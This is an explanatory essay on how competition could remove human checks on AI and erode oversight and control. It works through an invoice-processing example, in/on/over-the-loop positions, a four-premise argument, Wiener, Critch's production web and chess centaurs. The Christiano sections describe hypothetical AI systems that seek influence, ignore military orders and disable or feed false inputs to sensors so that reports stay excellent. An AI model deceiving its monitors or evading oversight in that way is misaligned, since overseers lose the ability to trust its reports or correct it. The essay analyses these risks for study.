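# Losing human oversight of AI once people no longer add value to production

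## What it means to add value, to oversee and to control

One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, gives an economic reason why people might lose control of AI. If AI works at least as well without a person in the process as with one, competition pushes firms to remove the person, and people lose the ability to supervise and correct the AI. The argument does not depend on AI being malicious. Its main terms (value, oversight and control) are everyday words that writers on the subject use for quite different things.

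A fictional example makes the differences easier to see. A company receives a thousand supplier invoices a month and processes them with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, and prepares the payment. A clerk looks at each prepared payment and approves it, changes it or sends it back.

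Processing an invoice through to payment is a production process, a repeated sequence of steps that turns a goal into a product or decision. Writing, reviewing and releasing software is another. Many writers call such a sequence a "loop". The clerk's approval is a human check, a step at which a person can inspect, change or stop the work before it continues.

### What a person adds to a step

A person's marginal value in a step of a process is how much better or worse the result is with them than without them, counting all costs and delays. This is different from skill, because a clerk who spots most errors can still have a low marginal value if few errors reach that step.

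Suppose a wrong payment costs $200 to fix, whether the agent or the clerk caused it. The table compares an early version of the agent, which gets 50 of every 1,000 invoices wrong, with a later version that gets five wrong.

| Per month | Early agent (50 errors) | Later agent (5 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the clerk catches | 40, saving $8,000 | 4, saving $800 |
| Correct payments the clerk wrongly changes | 10, costing $2,000 | 10, costing $2,000 |
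| The clerk's time | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Late fees and lost early-payment discounts | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Marginal value of the clerk | +$2,000 | −$5,200 |

The agent changes between the two columns, but the clerk is equally good in both and catches four errors in five. Even if the clerk were unpaid and caused no delay, the company would still lose $1,200 a month in the right-hand column, because the clerk overrules ten correct payments for every four wrong ones.

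The general form is short. Let *p* be the share of payments the agent gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors the clerk catches, *f* the share of correct payments the clerk spoils, *L* the cost of an error, and *c* the cost of the clerk's time and delay per invoice. The clerk's marginal value per invoice is then

$$V = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,L - c$$

As *p* falls towards zero, the first term disappears and *V* approaches −(*fL* + *c*). On this measure, anyone who makes occasional mistakes or costs anything has a negative marginal value beside a good enough agent. The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but they may change. A clerk who meets one error in two hundred invoices may stop looking hard, and a clerk who learns to interfere only when certain will spoil fewer correct payments. Whether *V* is positive or negative for real people is an empirical question, which people tend to skip when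 they talk about keeping "humans in the loop". The phrase implies that humans decide better than AI, as the news site Axios (2025) pointed out in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, but sometimes they do not.

The table covers only ordinary months. Suppose that a fraudster occasionally writes in the name of a large supplier to announce new bank details, the agent accepts the letter, and $2 million goes to the wrong account. If there is a 1 percent chance of such an attack in any month, and the clerk would stop half of them, the check is worth another $10,000 a month on average, more than enough to cover the $5,200. This is its safeguard value, meaning what a human check is worth for preventing rare, serious harm, as distinct from improving the average result. The company will have trouble seeing this value, because there is a 55 percent chance that five years pass without an attempt,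 and during that time the clerk appears in the accounts only as a loss. If losing $2 million would bankrupt the company, the check is worth more than $10,000 a month, because a bankrupt company can't recover the loss in later years.

People who design AI processes seem to require human approval where they expect this kind of harm. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of a public collection of loops for AI agents that write software, found human approval in 36 percent of them, concentrated on actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that touch live systems. This finding doesn't show whether the checks catch anything.

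Checking an agent's work can also keep it directed at what people want. An agent might pay every invoice correctly and still not do what the company's owners would like. They may prefer to pay small suppliers early in a bad winter, or to stop buying from a firm whose practices they have come to dislike. An error count would not show this, because it only measures whether the agent followed the existing rules. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer for a user, says that besides fixing errors, a person overseeing an agent supplies context and preferences and adapts the work when requirements change.

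The clerk can stop improving the average payment and still be worth employing, either to catch the forged letter or because of what the owners want. But the clerk may not do well in either case. A clerk who misses small errors through inattention may also miss the forged letter, and another program or a phone call to the supplier might catch it more cheaply. Much of the dispute about the wider argument is over what people still supply once they no longer improve the average, and whether anyone will pay for it.

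### In, on and over the loop

Preventing disaster and keeping the work on course may not require a person to be involved in every payment. The usual terms describe people by their position relative to the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's responses are used as training data.

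A person *in* the loop approves each decision, while a person *on* the loop watches a system run by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If the clerk goes on holiday, no supplier gets paid when the clerk's place is in the loop, but every supplier, including the fraudulent one, gets paid when it is on the loop. This example supports Baum and Laux's view that moving from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has a limited time to veto" is a change of kind, whereas older scales of automation treat it as one more small step towards autonomy.

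A person *over* the loop sets objectives and limits and reviews totals. In the company, this might be a finance director who forbids payments to new bank accounts without a phone call and reads a monthly summary. *Principles into Practice*, a set of definitions for military AI, describes the position as strategic oversight without granular control. The Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026) describes much the same role in public administration, where the responsible officials define the system's purpose, audit its results and can suspend it. In Baum and Laux's analysis, rules set in advance and reviews done afterwards shape future decisions, but neither lets the person intervene in a payment as it goes out.

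Each position also gives a different view. The finance director may notice that spending on packaging has doubled but will not notice one wrong account number, while the clerk sees the account number but may miss the doubling. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it, while someone who sees every action may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent does something irreversible before it asks, the survey calls this notification rather than control. A clerk on the loop therefore has control over a payment only while the bank can still recall the money.

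One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm lane changes, can override the choice of route, and can only adjust the emergency braking beforehand, because braking happens too fast for anyone to step in. The clerk might likewise approve payments above $10,000 and only watch the rest. This is one reason to distrust the labels alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as "in", "on" or next to a loop does little to convey who controls or oversees what.

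### Oversight and control

Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and describes it at more than one level of an organisation. In its hospital example, a radiologist overrides a faulty reading, while a committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients. In the invoice company, the clerk holds back a suspicious payment, and the finance director suspends the agent for that supplier after several such cases.

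Oversight does little if any of its parts is missing. A clerk who recognises the forged letter but has no authority to stop a payment does not oversee anything. Neither does a clerk who approves a payment every four seconds. That clerk is still in the loop, because no money moves without the click, but according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), an approval step that people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. A human check that formally exists but no longer changes outcomes is called nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping.

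Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a range of definitions and found them too diverse to yield a common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI.

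In all of these, people lose control of the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that the literature rarely explains what control is. They start from what people want to get done, and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count.

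Chin and colleagues name four requirements, and the invoice company can fail any of them. Its owners must be able to set goals and change them later, such as by deciding to pay small suppliers first. It needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that someone or something notices a bad payment, chooses a response and carries it out. It also needs enough capacity to handle the problems it faces, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. A company that can investigate ten suspicious invoices a day will struggle if a thousand arrive at once. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. If the company scores the agent on speed, the agent may pay doubtful invoices quickly.

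Control in this sense always belongs to someone in particular and applies at a certain level. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which controls its deliveries as long as its drivers bring the parcels on time, even though it does not steer the trucks. Similarly, removing the clerk ends the clerk's control over individual payments but may not reduce the owners' control over spending. It might even increase the owners' control, if the agent follows their rules more faithfully than the clerk did.

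Chin and colleagues' definition is so wide that a truck driver who skids on a wet road and recovers has lost control and regained it. They accept that loss of control in this sense is old, common and often harmless. Bengio and colleagues consider only severe cases. Both approaches are relevant to the argument about people's role in production, which concerns institutions as well as machines, and losses that people cannot reverse. In that argument, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or stop AI systems, or the institutions that run on them, when they want to. An owner who never looks at the payments but could step in whenever they wanted has delegated the work and kept control of it.

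People can lose oversight of AI without any AI seeking that outcome. Bengio and colleagues examine three conditions for what they call active loss of control: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A footnote distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes passive cases as ones where people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence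 overwhelms a court.

Suppose the invoice company drops the clerk's check. Two years later, nobody on the staff knows the suppliers personally. The suppliers have their own agents, which settle disputes with the company's agent in seconds, and the company has closed its old payment system to save the licence fee. The owners then want to change the payment terms, but discover that stopping the agent would mean paying nobody for six weeks, which would ruin them. The agent has not resisted or deceived anyone. One company's accounts are very different from a whole society, where people also have leverage, the influence that comes from others needing their work, taxes, purchases or consent. Even in this company, the owners could have handed every payment to the agent and still changed the terms later if they had kept a working manual payment system and two employees who knew the suppliers.

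## The argument step by step, and who has made it

The owners of the invoice company lost control of their payments through a series of decisions that each saved a little money. The wider argument is that whole industries and eventually whole societies could lose control of AI in much the same way. It has four premises.

1. In a growing range of work, AI alone does at least as well as AI with a person.
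2. Competing organisations then remove people from those steps, including the steps that served as checks.
3. People's control over AI, and over institutions, rests largely on those roles.
4. Nothing replaces that control in time, and it is hard to regain.

The conclusion is that people are likely to lose control of AI, or of the institutions that run on it.

### What each premise requires

The first premise is that people add zero or negative marginal value, meaning that AI working alone does at least as well as AI working with a person. If a clerk still improves the results of an AI system that reads invoices, the premise fails, even if the system reads them better than any clerk. The premise must also hold for the steps where people check AI, because a company that automates its typing but keeps its auditors has not given up any oversight. Wherever people still improve the result, firms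 have a selfish reason to keep them, so the argument does not apply.

A clerk who costs more than they save may keep the job anyway. The law or an insurer may require a human signature, or the owners may worry about the forged letter. The second premise is true only if competition outweighs such reasons, which happens most easily if firms that keep their checks lose customers to firms that drop them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, compares this pressure to natural selection. A rule that binds every competitor eases this pressure, because no firm can then gain an advantage by dismissing its clerks. If such rules exist and firms obey them, people will stay in the process even where AI would do better without them.

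The third premise requires people's other means of control, such as elections, ownership, courts and regulators, to depend on their jobs in production. A regulator, for example, may be unable to investigate a company in which no employee knows what the systems did. If these means work just as well when few people have such jobs, people can give up the work and keep control, as the owners of the invoice company might have done.

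The fourth premise combines a claim about speed with a claim about recovery. People might build new controls before the old ones disappear, perhaps by using some AI systems to monitor others. Or they might be late and still recover with tolerable losses, as the invoice company could have done with a working manual payment system. Either would prevent a lasting loss of control.

If any of the four premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. People might still lose control some other way, but this argument would be no reason to expect it.

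"Likely" is therefore a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.8. They give the second 0.7 if the first is true, the third 0.6 if the first two are true, and the fourth 0.5 if the other three are true. The probability of all four is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.168$$

or about 0.17. This person thinks that each premise, given the ones before it, is at least as likely to be true as false, and should still bet about five to one against the whole argument. With four equally probable steps, each needs a probability of about 0.84 to bring the total to one half, and about 0.97 to bring it to nine tenths.

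The calculation can also make the risk look too small. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, and whatever makes those true may make the next one more likely. For instance, a company that has dismissed its clerks has also lost the people who could restart the manual system. Someone who judges each premise on its own will miss this. Even 0.17 is a high probability for a loss of oversight that people may be unable to undo.

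The four probabilities also have to be about the same jobs, and the premises don't make clear which jobs "a growing range of work" covers. If it means invoices and customer service, the first premise is easy to believe, but people's control over society depends little on those jobs. If it means company boards, courts and armies, the third premise becomes much more plausible and the first much less so.

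Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break down several routes to catastrophe in a similar way and argue that evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others. They argue that handing authority to AI need not disempower people permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, a way to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They give no overall probability. They also warn against using one formula for every route that multiplies general factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because different factors matter on different routes.

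### Losing checks and losing leverage

The clerk at the invoice company could stop a payment. The company also needed the clerk, who could ask for a raise, go on strike or leave for a competitor, and the state taxed the clerk's wages. Replacing the clerk removes both a check on the AI and a person the company and the state had reason to keep content. Writers often treat these two losses as one, but they lead to different versions of the argument.

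In the oversight version, the checks on AI disappear, and people can no longer see or correct what it does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to companies that use AI to develop more AI. In the leverage version, institutions no longer need people and so stop serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this version.

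The oversight version leads to harm only if the AI does something that people would have wanted to stop, whereas the leverage version can lead to harm even if the AI follows its instructions perfectly. For example, a government with an obedient automated army no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. The government controls the AI, but most citizens have lost the protection of soldiers who might refuse.

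The remedies differ too. Suppose a country of 50 million workers required by law that trained human inspectors oversee every important AI system, and this took 100,000 people. The law might restore oversight, but it would give the other 49.9 million no new leverage. A generous income for every citizen would give people some influence over what companies produce, through their spending, but would not help anyone understand what the AI was doing. Evidence that software companies have stopped reviewing code supports the oversight version but has little bearing on whether voters will lose influence.

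Both versions differ from a sudden AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against people's will. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) presents the argument for that danger as a list of conditions too. The list begins with systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The economic argument can start with much less capable systems, because even an agent that never plans beyond the next payment can replace a clerk.

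People who notice an attempted takeover have an obvious reason to resist it, but managers who replace a clerk with AI see a saving, and they may be right. The two dangers can also combine, because an AI system that tried to seize power would meet fewer obstacles in companies that had already removed their human checks.

### Wiener on slow people and fast machines

As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but thought they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be useless.

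One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner finds out too late that production should have stopped six months earlier, and the stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the business. The owner could have stopped the factory at any time but did not know it was necessary. Wiener compares this kind of failure to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with working muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their body.

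Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He argued that it has no will and that its apparent intentions come from its programmer. This is a fair reply to the fear that machines will rebel, but it does not answer the bottle factory example, in which a factory with no will ruins its owner by doing exactly what its program specifies.

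Wiener's article supports the parts of the argument that concern control, but it does not go as far as the first premise. He expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of thinking for a long time, although that level might keep rising. He also did not think that competition forced people to give up control. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview for U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". If he was right, careful owners can protect themselves. Later writers were less hopeful, because a careful owner may lose the business to a careless one.

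### Christiano on goals that people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to unfold slowly than to come from a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His account begins with the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime, and AI widens that gap by trying a huge number of strategies.

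In one of Christiano's examples, a police force aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security. Eventually it achieves both by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the system grows more complex, improving the measures also becomes too hard for people, so they give that job to AI, which again pursues something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees.

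The second half of the essay describes something closer to a takeover. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave usefully only as long as doing so gains them more. Later, a war or a cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail together, when people depend on them too much to recover. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, leaving them with only "nominal authority".

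Christiano describes both the competitive pressure in the second premise and the difficulty of recovery in the fourth. But he presents all this as what may happen if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. The police example would turn out differently if the force's AI honestly tried to inform the public about crime. His essay therefore gives little support to the claim that people would lose control even of AI that tried to help them.

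### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) treats competition as the main cause. His story begins when technology companies start selling "management assistants", programs that study a firm's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. The programs spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that do not automate begin to fall behind.

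The most automated firms negotiate faster than the others, and a small economy forms among them. It includes companies in materials, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need no supplies from any other company, which is why Critch calls them a production web. One firm develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers receive very generous retirement packages.

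At this stage people are doing well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, since competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

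Critch then changes the details, but the outcome stays the same. In one variant, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand more detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. He concludes that fixing or shutting down a single AI system or company would not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

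Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story with a less certain ending, in which people may shut the web down but endure decades of hardship and possibly famine as a result. Their summary comes close to the four premises: AI spreads while it is helping its users, competition leads institutions to hand over control, people fail to agree on when to slow down, and the automated companies end up with no economic reason to protect human well-being. They also add a reason for firms to automate, which is that automated companies prefer to deal with each other because those deals close faster. A firm that keeps people in its negotiations may therefore lose trading partners even if its products are good.

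Critch and Russell cite industries such as oil, which people built and now find hard to regulate, as real examples. They also cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies wiped out more than $1 trillion in value within minutes. Nobody planned the crash, which supports the idea that automated systems can cause great harm when no one in particular is responsible. But people reversed the damage afterwards, so the crash is not an example of lasting loss of control.

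Critch's production web scenario has a central gap. The companies' owners need to breathe, so if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, it is hard to see why it would help destroy the air. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, but then the disaster looks like an ordinary failure to align AI, and competition only explains why people relied on the AI.

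A defender of the story could answer that the owners give up control in small steps. Each board holds fewer meetings with its automated chief executive because they take time, and wishes that all the other boards would stop doing the same. This is plausible, but it still requires governments not to intervene, and large states regularly restrict companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction.

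The argument also depends on how large a competitive disadvantage people are. Suppose some owners spend 5 percent of their income on keeping people safe and comfortable and reinvest 95 percent, while their competitors reinvest 99 percent. If both groups earn the same return, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the first group's share of it has fallen to about 69 percent of what it was. If human checks also halve the first group's rate of return, its share falls to less than 1 percent of what it was. On these invented figures, waiting for people sets owners back far more than supporting them does. The production web is therefore more convincing as a story about the loss of human checks than as a story about companies that cannot afford to keep humanity alive.

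Critch has come to consider the danger high. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimates a 44 percent chance that events from 2030 to 2040 will lead to human extinction, most likely through industries that can sustain an economy without people. This is a personal estimate, and extinction is a much worse outcome than loss of control. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, anyone arguing that extinction will happen also has to explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive anywhere.

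A week after Critch published the production web, Christiano posted a story in which people work much harder to keep control. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), they audit the auditors, install extra sensors and penalise AI systems for fraud discovered later. These measures work for years. But automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people can judge them only by results. When inspectors take a factory apart, they find machinery they cannot understand and have to ask another AI system whether it makes household goods or weapons. In the end, machines disable the sensors or feed them false inputs, so the reports remain excellent.

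Christiano did not offer this story as his main forecast. He assumed that alignment was harder, and society more competent, than he expected. Still, the story exposes a weakness in the second premise, that organisations remove people from the steps where they check AI. The inspectors in the story still have their jobs and can enter any factory, but they no longer understand what they find there.

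## The comparison with chess engines

In most work, it is hard to tell whether people still add anything to what AI can do alone. Chess is easier to judge, because every game has a result and players have worked with programs stronger than themselves for more than twenty years. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) describes chess as one of the first complex human activities that machines came to do better without human help. Both optimists and pessimists about people's future alongside AI have used chess as a precedent.

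### From Deep Blue to the centaurs

On 11 May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a PC running a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and proposes moves. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Since both players had engines, the match could not show whether a player with an engine was better than an engine alone.

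Chess players call a person who plays with engines a centaur. A better test of centaurs came in 2005, when the chess software company ChessBase hosted an online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any kind of help. About 50 teams entered the qualifier. The most feared entrant was Hydra, a supercomputer made for chess. That same month it beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, with five wins and a draw, as Weeks recounts in *The Year 2005 in Review*. Two versions of Hydra entered the freestyle tournament, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and only one was a machine playing by itself, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). ChessBase tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess entity on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

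Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and his even higher-rated colleague, who also had computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. The amateurs ran four engines on three ordinary computers. Kasparov attributed their success to how they "coached" the engines to look deeply into particular positions. He wrote that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

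This result made the centaur a popular model for the future of work. In *How To Become A Centaur*, Case (2018) argued that people and AI can do better together because they are good at different things. Case answered the objection that AI might also become good at the things people do better by citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance on all possible problems. But those problems include ones with no pattern, so the theorem doesn't rule out one program beating every person and every centaur at chess.

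### How thin the tournament evidence is

Teams in these tournaments chose their own hardware, engines and opening preparation, so a centaur's win over a machine could come from any of these. Hydra's team explained in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* that one of the two Hydra versions had been installed only two days before the 2005 event and had not been fully tested. A team running Hydra won the second freestyle tournament, ahead of several centaurs, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

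The series had eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The computer chess expert Kenneth Regan later used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to compare their games with games between engines from the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, freestyle teams hold 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice. They do slightly worse than the engines on the average size of their errors. It is unclear which measure is better. The matching measure may even penalize a centaur in positions where the person saw further than Stockfish did.

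The next large test was the Freestyle Battle of 2014, with 30 players and 90 minutes each per game, plus 15 seconds a move. According to the tournament director's report, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), the centaurs led the engines 53.5–42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They had 55.7 percent of the points, but they had also played White, which moves first and has a small advantage, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played White in half the games and scored at the same rate with each color, their share would have been about 54.4 percent. Even the uncorrected lead is a little less than two standard errors above an even score, so it could be luck. Against one privately developed engine on very strong hardware, the centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

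The evidence that centaurs beat engines is therefore fairly good for 2005, when the engines fell far short of the final, and weak for 2014. The evidence that people later became a handicap comes mostly from strong players' reports. Matches comparing the same engine with and without a human partner would be stronger evidence than either of these.

### What the person contributed

In a book, the economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess as a model for future jobs. In *What are humans still good for* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he listed four ways a person could improve on an engine: steering it away from unpromising lines, noticing where engines disagreed and having them look deeper there, managing the clock, and preparing an opening trap for a particular opponent.

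Cowen thought the second was the most important. A game from the 2014 tournament illustrates it through a missed chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, spent three and a half minutes on a move and then exchanged pieces into a drawn ending, since his engines rated the alternatives as equal. His opponent, watching a different engine, saw that an attacking move was much stronger. In later tests of the position described by Nickel, one engine found the winning move in three minutes, while another needed 80 minutes to rate it even slightly better than a draw. A centaur who knew which engine to trust and let it run would probably have won.

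People need time to use these advantages. Players on a computer chess forum that Cowen followed suspected that people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game, but still did at a day per move. Cowen also expected most of the four advantages to shrink as engines improved. Nearly perfect engines disagree less often, and when they do, it is harder to guess which one is right.

The engines of that time still relied on rules written by programmers and chess masters. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and a successor built on the same principle overtook the best conventional engine in 2019. These programs were strong in long-term planning, the part of the game where centaurs had been most useful. Anicker quotes a leading grandmaster who thinks human players can no longer correct engines. A former challenger for the world title recalled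 that ten years earlier he would have played a supercomputer without fear with a laptop to help him. By 2024 he was no longer sure that he would add anything to a supercomputer.

### Correspondence chess

If people need time to improve on an engine, they should do best in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. The world championship that began in 2013 seemed to support this. Its winner, Leonardo Ljubicic, spent two to three hours a day on analysis. In *A 30 month tournament*, Fischer (2016) took his success as proof that the game was more than copying an engine's moves. Several readers asked for an example of a move where Ljubicic had overruled the engine, but the article had none. Another reader made a better argument for Fischer's view, writing that he had climbed from a rating of 1800 to over 2500 on an eight-year-old computer, mainly by studying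 his opponents' openings.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won a later championship, describes how such an advantage arose and then disappeared. In one game, the engines of the day favoured a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting ending was a draw because the opponent could block the position, so he chose a different line that won. In the championship final, against newer engines, he tried to lure a pawn forward step by step. After his opponent's initial concession, the first advance he needed took dozens of moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he had to give up the plan. He won the title with two wins, one through an opponent's clerical error.

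According to figures on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in that championship were draws. In the next final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws. A month later there were nine wins, but participants in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) noted that a player had died in the meantime.

These draws show that differences between people have almost stopped affecting the result. One player rated 2530 reports in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* that he has won two games since 2017, one of them through a clerical error. But the draws do not prove that people add nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many players believe, a person who improves on an excellent engine's moves may be unable to turn the improvement into a win. And since both sides are centaurs, the results do not compare a centaur with an engine alone.

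### How long the centaurs lasted

The essayist Gwern estimated that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade", in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*. The era lasted nine years if it ran from the first freestyle tournament to the narrow lead of 2014, but nineteen if it ran from León to 2017, by which time Anicker thinks human intervention could only make engines worse. Its end is harder to date in correspondence chess.

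Gwern estimated that people could improve on the best programs for a year at best in Go, which computers took much longer to master than chess. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but lost one game after misjudging a position. Gwern thought a champion might have caught such errors, but that people were a liability to the version that played the following year. This estimate is rougher than the one for chess because it is based on how strong the program looked, not on a series of tournaments between centaurs and programs.

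### When overruling an engine helps

A centaur can only do better than the engine by changing what it does. Suppose the person sometimes overrides the engine's move. Let *q* be the share of overrides that are right, *G* the average gain from a right one and *L* the average loss from a wrong one. Overriding helps only if

$$qG > (1-q)L$$

or, put differently, if *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

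Suppose, using invented numbers, that a player overrides an engine five times a game. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. At first 60 percent of the overrides are right. A right override raises the player's expected score by 0.05 points, and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. The average override then gains 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01 points, or five points over 100 games.

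A few years later the engine is better and the player is as good as before. Now only 20 percent of the overrides are right. A right one gains 0.02 points, because the engine's own move was nearly as good, while a wrong one still loses 0.05. The average override loses 0.036 points, or 18 points over 100 games. The player would need to be right 71 percent of the time to break even, up from 50 percent. A better engine therefore raises the break-even rate while making the player's overrides less likely to be right.

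People working with a chess engine become a liability when they don't know which of their corrections are wrong. If they knew, they would stop making those corrections and lose only time. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied this problem with simulated teams in *Modeling the Centaur*. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human play, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose between their moves.

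When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 percent against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 35 percent. The team scored 54 percent with a manager trained on the results of earlier games. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither this manager nor a strong chess engine in the same role could make the team better than Leela alone. An "oracle" with the unfair advantage of trying out both moves against the actual opponent still improved the team, mostly by choosing Maia's move in a small number of important positions. Maia's moves could therefore still help, but the managers without that advantage could not tell when to use them.

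### What a rating gap means

The difference in strength between people and engines is now enormous. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player with rating *R*<sub>A</sub> has an expected score against a player with rating *R*<sub>B</sub> of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

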